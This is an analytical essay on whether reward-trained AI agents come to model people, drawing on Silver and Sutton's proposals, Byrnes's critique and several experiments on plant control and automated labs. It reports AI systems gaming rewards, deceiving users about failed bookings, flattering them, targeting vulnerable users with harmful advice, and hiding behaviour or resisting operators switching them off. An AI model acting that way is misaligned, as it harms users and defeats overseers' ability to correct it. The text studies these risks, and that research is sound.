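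A sensor can measure carbon dioxide without anyone's help, but the level depends partly on what people burn. An agent rewarded for reducing it might have to predict whether drivers would respond to a fuel tax. It would then need a model of drivers because they are part of its environment (premise 3), even though its reward is physical. Control systems in industrial plants and laboratories avoid this problem to the extent that people affect neither the measurement nor the process.

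An exam result depends on what the student learned, which questions the examiner set and how someone marked the answers. An educational assistant could improve the result by teaching well, or by learning which topics the examiner favours. Profit depends on customers, competitors, suppliers and accounting rules.

These signals call for models of people at different levels of detail. To increase total sales, an agent may need only an aggregate model of customers. To raise one user's satisfaction, it does better with a model of that individual, because one person may give a 6 out of 10 to an experience that another would give a 9. A model of the patient's mental state might help an agent interpret reports of pain, since a patient may play down the pain to avoid going to hospital. But if the patient always understates it by two points, the agent can learn to add two points without modeling the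 patient's mental state.

Sutton has stressed how much other people's minds matter, though as an argument against synthetic training data. He told the hosts of Sequoia Capital's podcast that an intelligent assistant has to know what its user wants. He also said that he had been talking to them about investing that day, so he cared what was going on in their minds, and that he could not learn that from any synthetic data.

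### Why predicting people pays

Suppose an agent in state *s* takes action *a*, a person responds with *h*, and the response earns a reward *r*(*h*). The agent's expected reward is

Σₕ *P*(*h* | *s*, *a*) × *r*(*h*).

The delivery robot could learn how often doors opened without distinguishing residents from faulty motors. But an agent rewarded with likes can't learn how often an action earns a reward without learning how often people press the like button, which is already an aggregate model of their behavior. If different people like different things, the agent can get more likes by telling them apart.

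The code editor Cursor provides a commercial example. It suggests edits as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. In September 2025, the company described how it trains the suggestion model on this behaviour, releasing new versions to users often and learning from their responses. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and staying silent earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

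0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if *p* is above 0.25. It doesn't need an exact value for *p*, but it has to predict whether *p* is above that threshold. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and that its acceptance rate was 28% higher in relative terms. The model had already learned from human-written code, so this training improved its existing ability to make predictions about programmers.

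An agent can also raise its reward by changing the person. Suppose a news app earns 1 point per click. A user clicks on gardening articles 50% of the time and on political articles 40% of the time, but after one day of political articles the user gets hooked and clicks on them 80% of the time from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the two policies have these returns:

- Gardening every day: 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5
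- Politics every day: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 7.6

Training would favour politics for any γ above 0.25. An agent that maximises only the next click would stay with gardening. The longer horizons that Silver and Sutton want therefore make influencing people more rewarding, and an agent that plans this influence needs to know how people change.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system trained to maximise a reward has an incentive to influence the source of that reward by any means available. They list several human weaknesses that such a system could exploit, including changeable emotions and beliefs and a limited view of what the system does.

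This claim is about which behaviour training rewards. The resulting agent need not pursue reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about common methods that train a policy directly on reward, uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to fetch pizza may pursue pizza rather than reward. Similarly, the news app may become good at hooking users without representing clicks as its goal. This distinction doesn't undermine premise 4, which only requires training to favour policies that fit people's reactions.

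### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton mention an argument that a single reward signal could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because reaching even a simple goal in a complex environment can take many skills. An agent that maximised profit, for instance, might have to learn engineering, law and salesmanship. But they accept that a single fixed signal would make a poor general assistant, since someone who wants to learn Spanish has no use for an agent that maximises steps. They sketch a reward that adapts to its user:

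1. The user states a goal, such as "improve my fitness".
2. The agent acts, and the environment returns grounded signals **x**, such as heart rate, sleep and steps.
3. A neural network with weights φ takes in the signals **x** and the agent's interactions *u* with the user. It outputs a single reward, *r* = *R*_φ(**x**, *u*).
4. A learning procedure adjusts the agent's policy π to raise its return from these rewards.
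5. The user says how satisfied they are, and a second procedure adjusts φ so that the resulting policy will get better feedback.

In notation, the lower level finds the best policy for the current reward network,

π_φ = arg max over π of E[ Σ γᵗ *R*_φ(**x**ₜ, *u*ₜ) ],

and the upper level finds the network whose policy gets the best feedback *F* from the user,

φ\* = arg max over φ of E[ *F*(π_φ) ].

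The scheme is attractive because it needs little human input. A wristband can supply heart-rate data all day, while the user might comment only once a week. Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning in this way.

For the fitness goal, suppose the reward network adds up three changes from the user's starting point, and that the assistant is choosing between two plans:

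| Plan | Fall in resting heart rate (beats per minute) | Extra sleep per night (hours) | Extra steps per day (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard evening runs | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Daytime walks | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If each unit is worth 0.5 at first, the runs score 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and the walks score 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, so the assistant recommends running. When the user then complains of exhaustion, the upper level raises the value of an hour's sleep to 2. The runs now score 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 and the walks score 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5, so the assistant recommends walking instead.

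These scores assume that the user follows the plan. If the user would skip half of the runs but none of the walks, and half the runs bring half the benefit, the running plan scores only 1.25 under the original weights. The assistant should then have recommended walks from the start. All three signals measure a body or its movements, but to maximise them the assistant has to predict what this person will be willing to do.

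The user also acts as an overseer, because their feedback can change the agent's reward. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant whose world model predicts its user's heart rate and future dialogue. That dialogue includes the complaints that would alter the reward, so an assistant that can predict those complaints has a simple model of its overseer.

Whether the assistant gains from using that model depends on details the sketch leaves open. If its training accounts for how its future rewards will change, the assistant could benefit from preventing a complaint that would make its reward harder to earn. If the training treats the current weights as permanent, the assistant has no such incentive. Silver and Sutton also suggest in a footnote that one could view the user's feedback as the agent's overall reward, with the network as a means of obtaining it. On that reading, predicting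 and influencing the user's feedback directly helps the agent earn reward.

### Can an agent game every reward?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* collected points by driving in circles without finishing the race. A coding agent might similarly replace the tests for its program with a line that always reports success.

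Silver discussed the problem on Google DeepMind's podcast in April 2025. The presenter, Hannah Fry, pointed out that an agent told to minimise someone's resting heart rate could do well by reducing it to zero. Silver replied that human feedback could correct the choice of reward, because the user could say they were starting to feel uncomfortable. He applied the same idea to the thought experiment of an AI that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. He said that if the system's overall goal were human well-being, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, it would change its mix of rewards once the paperclips began to upset people. Silver added that he did not claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

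The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that this plan would fail with a sufficiently capable agent. He gives ways to game each of Silver and Sutton's examples. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker. The agent could drug the user to increase their sleep, or threaten to kill them unless they exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

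In the fitness example, a paint shaker that added 50,000 steps a day would be worth 25 points under either set of weights, ten times as much as the better exercise plan. The upper level could give steps no weight, but the agent would then have a reason to look for a way to trick the heart-rate monitor.

Byrnes argues that the objection also applies to distress signals. If they are part of the reward, the agent can score higher by forcing people to show less distress, modifying them so that they do, or exploiting how the system measures it. Feedback has the same problem, since a user can press a button marked "good" out of fear as well as satisfaction.

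For the two-level scheme, Byrnes imagines two large buttons, marked "good" and "bad", that train a small system inside the reward function. That system sets the weights on a hundred real-world measurements, such as profits and Facebook likes. The upper level can search for the weights that produce the best outcome for people when a very capable agent maximises the resulting reward, but if every choice of weights leads to disaster, the best one does too. Byrnes calls the set of possible rewards "a 100-dimensional snake pit".

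The step from *V* to a conclusion is valid, so the argument depends on whether every reward in the family is disastrous. Byrnes supports this claim with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he can't game, but he doesn't prove it. The danger also depends on what the agent can do. A health assistant that can only send messages can't attach the tracker to a paint shaker, although it could persuade the user to do that or to put the tracker on a dog. Byrnes is mainly concerned with agents that can plan and act in the world much better than people.

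The timing of the feedback matters for the same reason. Developers normally deal with specification gaming by watching what an agent does, switching it off and changing the reward. This works for an agent steering a boat in a video game. Byrnes expects it to fail once an agent can foresee its developers' intervention and plan around it, for example by hiding its behavior. Silver's scheme corrects the reward after people show distress, so it works only if the agent leaves them able to show distress.

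A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that an agent would get negative feedback for bad behaviour while it was still too weak to coerce anyone, and so would learn better values early on. Byrnes answered by analogy with a chess program, which soon learns that losing its queen is bad but, as it gets stronger, discovers positions in which sacrificing the queen wins. An agent that keeps learning may likewise discover that coercion brings more reward in some new circumstances. Whether it would explore such options depends on the learning method. Neither side had experimental evidence from such an agent.

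Another commenter suggested that specification gaming would also hold back AI capabilities, so developers would have to solve it before building very capable agents. Byrnes thinks a reward button could postpone the problem. Someone could ask an agent to earn a billion dollars, then press the button only after checking the bank account. The agent would have good reason to do the job properly until it became able to seize the button. This is an extreme case of premise 4, because all of the agent's reward depends on one person's decision.

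Shortening the agent's horizon might help. An agent asked to improve someone's fitness over the next hour has little reason to acquire money or take control of an exam board. But this would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and Byrnes agrees with them that very capable AI probably needs it.

Byrnes thinks a safe reward probably exists, since human brains learn partly from rewards and many people are kind, but he doesn't know what it is. He also argues that an agent could understand people very well without caring about them, so whether it learns to model them is a separate issue. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he predicts that such failures will again become a serious problem in future reinforcement learning systems because developers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's reward network would be learned, so it might capture more of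 what the user means than a few handwritten lines of code. Byrnes thinks agents would still game a learned reward, but in a different way.

Sutton's view differs from Silver's. He told Patel in 2025 that an agent's reward function is arbitrary. A chess player's reward might be for winning, and a squirrel's might involve nuts. When Patel suggested giving AI systems "prosocial" values, as parents try to do with their children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. But he said it was very important that change be voluntary rather than imposed on people. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of one of his talks, reports that he also warned against restricting AI agents to an inferior status.

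These remarks raise doubts about whether people should try to fix the values of future AI, but they don't show that the two-level scheme would work. Byrnes's clearest cases, such as an agent waiting for a chance to murder its users, don't depend on agreement about universal values.

Byrnes's examples also limit premise 4. An agent has to know what an examiner wants and fears in order to bribe them, but it only has to know how a step counter works to fake steps with a paint shaker, and it can then stop predicting whether the user will go for a walk. A reward that comes from people therefore encourages human models only while the agent can't tamper with the measurement directly. Securing the tracker would remove the shortcut that needs no human model, leaving persuasion, coercion and honest help as ways to earn the reward.

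### Language models trained on user feedback

Williams and colleagues tested whether training on users' approval produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle until the approval rate stopped rising.

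The simulated users were language models, mostly another copy of the same Llama model. The researchers used 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Some users discussed personal problems as if with a therapist, and some wanted a booking that the chatbot's software could not make. Others asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, or asked political questions that revealed their opinions.

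At first, all the users were willing to reward bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence if a user wanted encouragement. It learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme. These behaviours emerged even though the original chatbot's safety training worked against most of them.

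The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful advice, as few as 2% in the most extreme version. These vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others made their own decisions. Each user's background information contained hints about their character.

The chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Simple arithmetic shows why training favours this. Suppose vulnerable users give +1 for harmful encouragement and −1 for good advice, and other users do the reverse. The average rewards are then:

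- Harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- Good advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- Harmful encouragement for vulnerable users only: 1

Targeting adds only 0.04 to the average reward from good advice, but that was enough for agents to learn it in training. An agent has to predict which group a user belongs to before it can earn the extra reward, so this is a direct example of premise 4.

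The trained chatbot gave good advice to one user and bad advice to another who differed only in character. This comparison resembles the test of swapping two people with different habits, and it shows that the chatbot was not treating everyone as an average user. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible. But the chatbot may have learned only which cues go with approval, just as the chimpanzees may have learned only cues from a rival's gaze, so the result doesn't establish that it was reasoning about what users believed.

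Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out training conversations it rated as harmful. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings but began to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler tactic.

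The filter removed conversations in which the chatbot lied but missed those in which it nudged users. The nudging earned approval, so training reinforced it, and the chatbot didn't need a model of the filter. Training can therefore fit an agent's behaviour to its overseers' weaknesses even if the agent never models the overseers.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to reveal the problem. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model. To find the problem, an examiner would have had to test the chatbot with users like the ones it had learned to exploit.

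When the researchers let a version of the model trained with users of whom 10% were vulnerable write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

Most of the training used a horizon of only one or two messages. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps but found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, which they attributed to unstable training. An agent can learn manipulation with a short horizon if the person approves at once. The news app was rewarded only after its user changed, whereas these users already wanted to hear bad advice.

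Williams and colleagues think the danger is greater with users than with paid raters. A model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that raters have on average. A system with information about its user can exploit that person's particular weaknesses. The health assistant, with months of data about one person, would be especially well placed to do this.

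The main limitation is that no real people took part. The model learned to predict how another language model would play a vulnerable person, and real users might react differently. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and others that did have human participants. In that study, training on human feedback led models to persuade people that wrong answers were right.

A milder version of the problem appeared with real users in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said in early May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Small user tests before the release had looked favourable,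 although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

People also sometimes blame reward for behavior it may not have caused. Byrnes notes in a short post that people call it reward hacking when OpenAI's o3 lies to users, even though a deployed model normally receives no reward. The lying would count as reward hacking only if it had led to high reward during training, and outsiders didn't know whether it had.

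Llama and GPT-4o learned from enormous amounts of human text before they were trained on user approval. That text described gullible people, flattery and false reassurance, so user feedback only had to make the models apply this knowledge in a new way. The experiments are good evidence about agents on the mixed route, which learn from text first and experience later, but much weaker evidence that an agent would develop a model of the people around it from experience alone.

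### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos that people see, are closer to that case. Many learn from clicks and viewing times and don't need text. Williams and colleagues cite two studies in which such systems had an incentive to influence their users.

In one of them, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a news recommender that learned by trial and error from users' clicks. The agent learned to show users polarising content early on, which made them more likely to click on similar content later. The news app in the earlier example used the same strategy. The agent had no human writing to learn from, so whatever it learned about its users came from their responses.

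In the other study, Micah Carroll, who had led the 2019 *Overcooked* study, and colleagues examined recommenders that plan over many steps. They argued in 2022 that such a system has an incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones easier to satisfy. Using records of past interactions, they trained a model to predict how users' preferences would change under different recommendations. In simulation, they could use its predictions to penalise unwanted shifts, and the recommender still kept users engaged. They built this explicit model of users to protect them, though the polarising recommender had needed no separate component to exploit its users.

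Both studies used simulated users whose preferences changed according to rules the researchers had written, and those rules are much simpler than a person. Even so, Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent shows that an agent without text can learn from human-generated signals how its actions will change the people who produce them. It could earn its reward using a record of what users had clicked on and how that affected their later clicks, without representing why anyone became polarised.

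## Real-world domains with few people: plant control and automated labs

Some learning systems run machinery or chemical experiments and are rewarded according to instrument readings, not human approval. They are the best counterexamples to the argument's first premise, that environments rich enough to teach an agent general skills contain people. Such systems have cut energy bills, held fusion plasma in shape and found cheaper ways to make proteins. But each has a narrow job, and people still affect its work, sometimes indirectly, such as when experiments have to queue for an incubator.

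### Data centres

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat that a data centre's computers give off. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that DeepMind trained on records from thousands of sensors in Google's data centres. The records covered temperatures, power, pump speeds and set points, which are the target values that equipment is set to hold. Some networks predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to its computers' energy use. Others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended change would stay within operating limits. In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations cut the energy needed for cooling by 40%.

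By 2018 the system was controlling the equipment directly. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes how every five minutes the system collects sensor readings, predicts the effects of various cooling actions, and picks the one that should use the least energy without breaking safety limits. DeepMind reported average savings of about 30% after a few months. One of Google's operators was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

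It is less clear how much of this was learning from experience. The 2016 networks learned from records of plants run by staff and their hand-written rules, which is close to learning from demonstrations. Silver and Sutton list data-centre cooling among the successes of reinforcement learning, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves Google's system out of its confirmed cases because it found no public primary source showing that the system was more than predictive control. A 2025 system is a clearer case. It was trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data and saved 14–21% in a production data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026).

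A data centre's servers produce more heat when more people search or watch videos, but their total load changes slowly enough that a controller can treat it as one more reading.

### Offices, shops and homes

Commercial buildings are harder to cool because the people inside come and go. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live trials of an agent called BCOOLER on a university campus and in a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

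Every five minutes, the agent received 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It then chose 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was the negative of the chiller plant's energy use over those five minutes. To make each choice, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted the energy use that would follow from each over the next 15 minutes. The agent discarded any combination predicted to break a limit on temperature or flow, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. About 5% of the time, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn more.

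The researchers had no simulator, and the real plant produced only about 300 samples a day. They had some months of records from the rule-based controllers already in use. But those controllers nearly always chose the same settings, so networks trained on the records learned to ignore the settings. The researchers eventually trained only on BCOOLER's own data, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controllers. This fits Silver and Sutton's view that agents need to learn from their own actions, but the trials were too short to measure how much the change helped.

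BCOOLER and the rules controlled the cooling on alternate days for three months. After adjusting for weather and load, BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It had also learned to correct for a faulty thermometer. A chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main pipe, where the water had to stay below 45°F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, and the water in the main pipe came out at 45°F.

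People affected this system in several ways. Their bodies, lights and computers produced much of the heat, which followed daily and weekly cycles. Building managers chose many of the limits, some of which conflicted, so no action could satisfy them all. An operator had to flip a switch before BCOOLER's settings took effect, and could flip it back at any time. Maintenance changed the plant itself, because cleaning a chiller's heat exchanger immediately makes the chiller more efficient.

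To avoid wear, a chiller could not turn on or off more than once in two hours. Before switching one off, an operator or agent has to judge whether the remaining chillers can cope for that long, which may depend on whether the restaurants are about to fill up. Luo and colleagues wrote a rule for this decision and left the learned part of the agent to plan 15 minutes ahead. So BCOOLER did not make the decision for which a forecast of people's movements would have been most useful.

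### What a cooling controller could infer about people

Suppose a controller in an office building sees only the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the chiller's power draw. It has no cameras, door counters or staff calendar. While the indoor temperature is steady, the heat coming in must equal the heat going out:

*U*(*T*ₒ − *T*ᵢ) + *B* + *qN* = η*P*.

*U* is the heat that leaks in per degree of difference between the outdoor temperature *T*ₒ and the indoor temperature *T*ᵢ. *B* is the heat from equipment that is always on, *N* is the number of people, and *q* is the heat each person adds, including their computer and lights. The chiller draws power *P* and removes η units of heat per unit of electricity.

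Suppose *U* is 5 kW per degree, *B* is 20 kW, *q* is 0.25 kW and η is 4. On a day when it is 30°C outside and 22°C inside, the chiller draws 25 kW and so removes 100 kW of heat. Leakage accounts for 40 kW and the permanent equipment for 20 kW. The remaining 40 kW corresponds to 160 people.

The controller could model these people without identifying them as people. It might represent them as 40 kW of extra heat that arrives between eight and half past nine, dips at lunchtime and disappears at weekends. From this pattern it could detect a public holiday by mid-morning, or a fall in the number of people who come in on Fridays. The estimates would be rough, since sunshine through the windows also adds heat.

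All of this is an aggregate model, and going further would gain the controller very little. Suppose the building has 200 staff, each of whom comes in on 80% of working days, independently of the others. The average attendance is 160, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 5.7 people,

or about 1.4 kW of heat. Knowing exactly who will come in tomorrow would therefore remove a typical error of 1.4% of the cooling load. Knowing that tomorrow is Saturday removes an error of 40 kW. If the chiller adjusts in steps of 5 kW, the extra knowledge would rarely even change what the controller does. And if its forecast is slightly wrong, the next temperature reading will show it.

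Staff absences aren't always independent. A rail strike might keep half the staff at home and cut the load by 20 kW. That drop would be worth predicting, but the controller would need data on the trains rather than on each employee.

Individual habits matter more if each room has its own sensor and cooling. In an office with one occupant, that person adds either 0.25 kW of heat or none, so a controller can save energy by learning that the occupant never comes in on Fridays. The controller is then modeling an individual, like the thermostat that learns a family's hours. How much detail about people is useful depends on how many of them share what the agent controls.

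A longer horizon could also give the controller a reason to model its overseers. Suppose it uses 10 kW less than the old rules, but operators dislike one of its habits and switch it off for a week. The building then uses an extra 1,680 kWh. A controller that plans 15 minutes ahead takes at most 2.5 kWh of this into account. One that plans months ahead could benefit from learning which habits annoy operators, provided its designers count the energy the building uses while the controller is off. It might also discover that staff go home early when the building is stuffy, which reduces the load. The managers' temperature limits, which keep people comfortable, would block this shortcut too.

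### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) presents a controller, developed with the Swiss Plasma Center, that learned to command the full set of magnetic coils. Other teams have since tried reinforcement learning on tokamaks in the United States, China and South Korea.

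One of these is DIII-D in San Diego. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks to control the plasma's shape and position. A network receives raw readings from dozens of magnetic sensors, along with the coil currents, and sends commands to 18 coils every 250 microseconds. The reward is 1 when the plasma matches its target shape and falls towards 0 as it moves away from that shape.

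All training took place in a simulator, with starting conditions based on past experiments, and took less than a day per controller. On the real machine, the controllers reached their targets at the first attempt, and the better ones kept the plasma's edge within 1.5 cm of the target and its centre within 1 cm. One test lasted three seconds, longer than anything the controller had trained on.

During those three seconds nobody can do much. The controller issues 4,000 commands a second, or about 800 in the fifth of a second that a person needs to react. Human decisions hardly change on that timescale, so the controller can treat them as fixed.

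But people decide a great deal beforehand. At DIII-D, researchers choose which earlier experiment the target shape comes from. Staff may rewire the coils' power supplies to get a different shape, and each controller works with only one wiring. People also set the heating. In one early test it was stronger than in the experiment the controller had trained on, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues then trained new controllers on a wider range of pressures, and these worked well when the heating changed, without having to predict when someone would change it.

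Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, then trained a single controller for a range of goals. An operator specifies how the plasma's current, density and shape should change, and the controller computes the coil currents and gas supply. It has run only in simulation, on a model of the Chinese tokamak EAST. Across 1,024 sets of targets, it brought the plasma into the required type of configuration 86% of the time and kept it there until the end of the run 58% of the time.

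This controller shows that an agent can be flexible within a single domain without having any people to predict. It can pursue many goals, and by the reasoning of Richens and colleagues, an agent that did this well enough would have to contain a model of its environment. But none of its goals involve people and its simulator contains no people, so the model would be of plasma.

The controller's behaviour does show signs of its designers' choices. They gave it a large bonus for moving the plasma into the new configuration, because a controller with no bonus could earn a good reward without attempting the move. With the bonus, it stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified. Adishchev and colleagues think the faster stretching may make the transition smoother.

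### A factory's heating

Factory heating networks respond more slowly than plasma, and their control has to account for working hours and electricity prices. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that ran the heating of a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The network includes a boiler, a heat store and two units that burn gas to produce heat and electricity.

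Every three minutes, the agent received storage temperatures, current demand for heat and electricity, energy prices, and whether the factory was in production. It chose one of three settings for each of the four machines, giving 81 possible actions. Its reward combined energy and maintenance costs with penalties for water that was too cold and for switching machines on too often. It trained in a simulator that engineers had adjusted to match the real network. Each training episode lasted seven days to cover both weekdays and weekends.

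The agent beat the factory's usual rules in simulation but did worse in a three-day trial on the real network:

| | Rules, simulated | Agent, simulated | Rules, real | Agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in water temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

The agent kept the system stable by constantly charging and discharging the heat store, and it never used the second gas unit. It did not take advantage of changing electricity prices, one of the main ways to save money. Lademann and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of forecasts in its inputs and partly to a reward and discount factor that gave too little weight to later savings.

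Electricity prices and factory schedules depend on what many people do, so the missing forecasts were a kind of aggregate human model that could have helped this agent. Lademann and colleagues also warn that operators may reject a controller whose behavior looks strange to them, even if it performs well, so the agent might have benefited from a model of its overseers too.

### The A-Lab and what counts as new

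An automated lab also deals mostly with materials. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the choice as a formula, in which the best next experiment *a* is the one with the highest value of

E[*U*(*y*, *a*)] + η*I*(*a*) − λ Cost(*a*) − κ Risk(*a*).

*U* is how useful the result *y* would be, and *I* is how much the experiment should reveal about what is still unknown. The weights η, λ and κ set the importance of information, cost and risk. The robots and chemicals produce *y*, but someone has to decide what makes a result useful and how much risk to accept.

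The A-Lab at Berkeley shows how much can depend on that decision. Its robots mix and bake powders and scan the products with X-rays. In 2023 its team reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days, without human intervention. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and *Nature* later corrected the paper (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*).

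A scanner can measure a powder's structure, but whether the material is new depends on whether anyone has made it before and on what experts accept as proof. If an agent is rewarded for new materials, its reward therefore comes partly from people, much as a tutor's reward might come from exam results.

By June 2026 the A-Lab was working about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, and an AI agent was interpreting its results and proposing further experiments. When a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, a graduate student gets a message and tries to fix the problem remotely. People still set the direction of research and decide what to test. The original lab also used knowledge extracted from scientific papers, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), so human writing shaped its choices from the start.

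### Labs with text-trained planners

Human text has an even larger role when a language model plans the experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a protein cheaply in a liquid extracted from bacteria, without living cells.

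GPT-5 designed recipes to test in plates with 384 small wells. Robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. In six months the lab tested about 36,000 recipes and produced almost 150,000 data points. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

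Staff loaded the ingredients, and Ginkgo employees wrote the instructions for the machines. GPT-5 noted early on that identical wells gave very different results, so staff changed some of the chemical stocks to make the robots' measurements more precise. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested adding were not for sale, so it had to do without them. When other users kept the lab busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20.

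People also influenced which designs the lab ran. In the early rounds, a second language model acted as a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a lab, and criticised GPT-5's proposals. This made no obvious difference, since some of the best recipes came from designs that the second model had given low scores. In the last round, the system scored GPT-5's reasoning against criteria written by human experts.

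Above all, GPT-5 had learned from human text before its first experiment, so it already had a model of humans, whether or not making protein required one. It designed the first 7,502 recipes without any example to work from. Later the researchers gave it internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Its results improved sharply, but the researchers had improved two key ingredients at about the same time, so it is unclear how much the paper helped.

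*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (November 2026) describes a small experiment in which a robot mixes dyes, measures the light they absorb, and tries again until the mixture matches a target. The robot ran for more than 24 hours in total without human help, making 48 attempts in each of six runs. A language model matched the targets in fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that chooses each trial based on the results so far. Bayesian optimisation uses no text about dyes or people, so human text seems to save time on a task like this without being essential.

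Even planners that were not trained on text can start with human knowledge. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes a lab that builds experts' feedback into its statistical planner's initial assumptions.

Two other recent labs rely on language-model agents but keep people in charge. Zhang Mengran (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, that Google's agent designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In one search it found what seemed to be a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule didn't recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still review its molecules, check its plans and supervise the robot.

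In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto let agents develop new robot skills when an experiment needs them. The agents learn about equipment from pictures and documents, and practise in simulation. In one experiment, the robots made tiny light-emitting crystals called quantum dots in 96 wells, over eight hours and 19 stages. Researchers had set the goal and approved the plan.

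### How people enter physical domains

The routes in these plants and labs differ in what an agent would gain by modelling the people behind them:

| Route | Example | Human model that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Staff, shoppers and diners heat a building | Aggregate, or individual if one person has a room |
| Prices | Electricity costs more at busy times | Aggregate |
| Targets and limits | A physicist chooses a plasma shape | None while the target stays fixed |
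| Repairs and rewiring | Someone cleans a heat exchanger | Aggregate, if the work follows a schedule |
| Supplies and shared machines | Other users delay a plate | Aggregate |
| Overrides | An operator switches the controller off | Overseer, if the agent plans far enough ahead |
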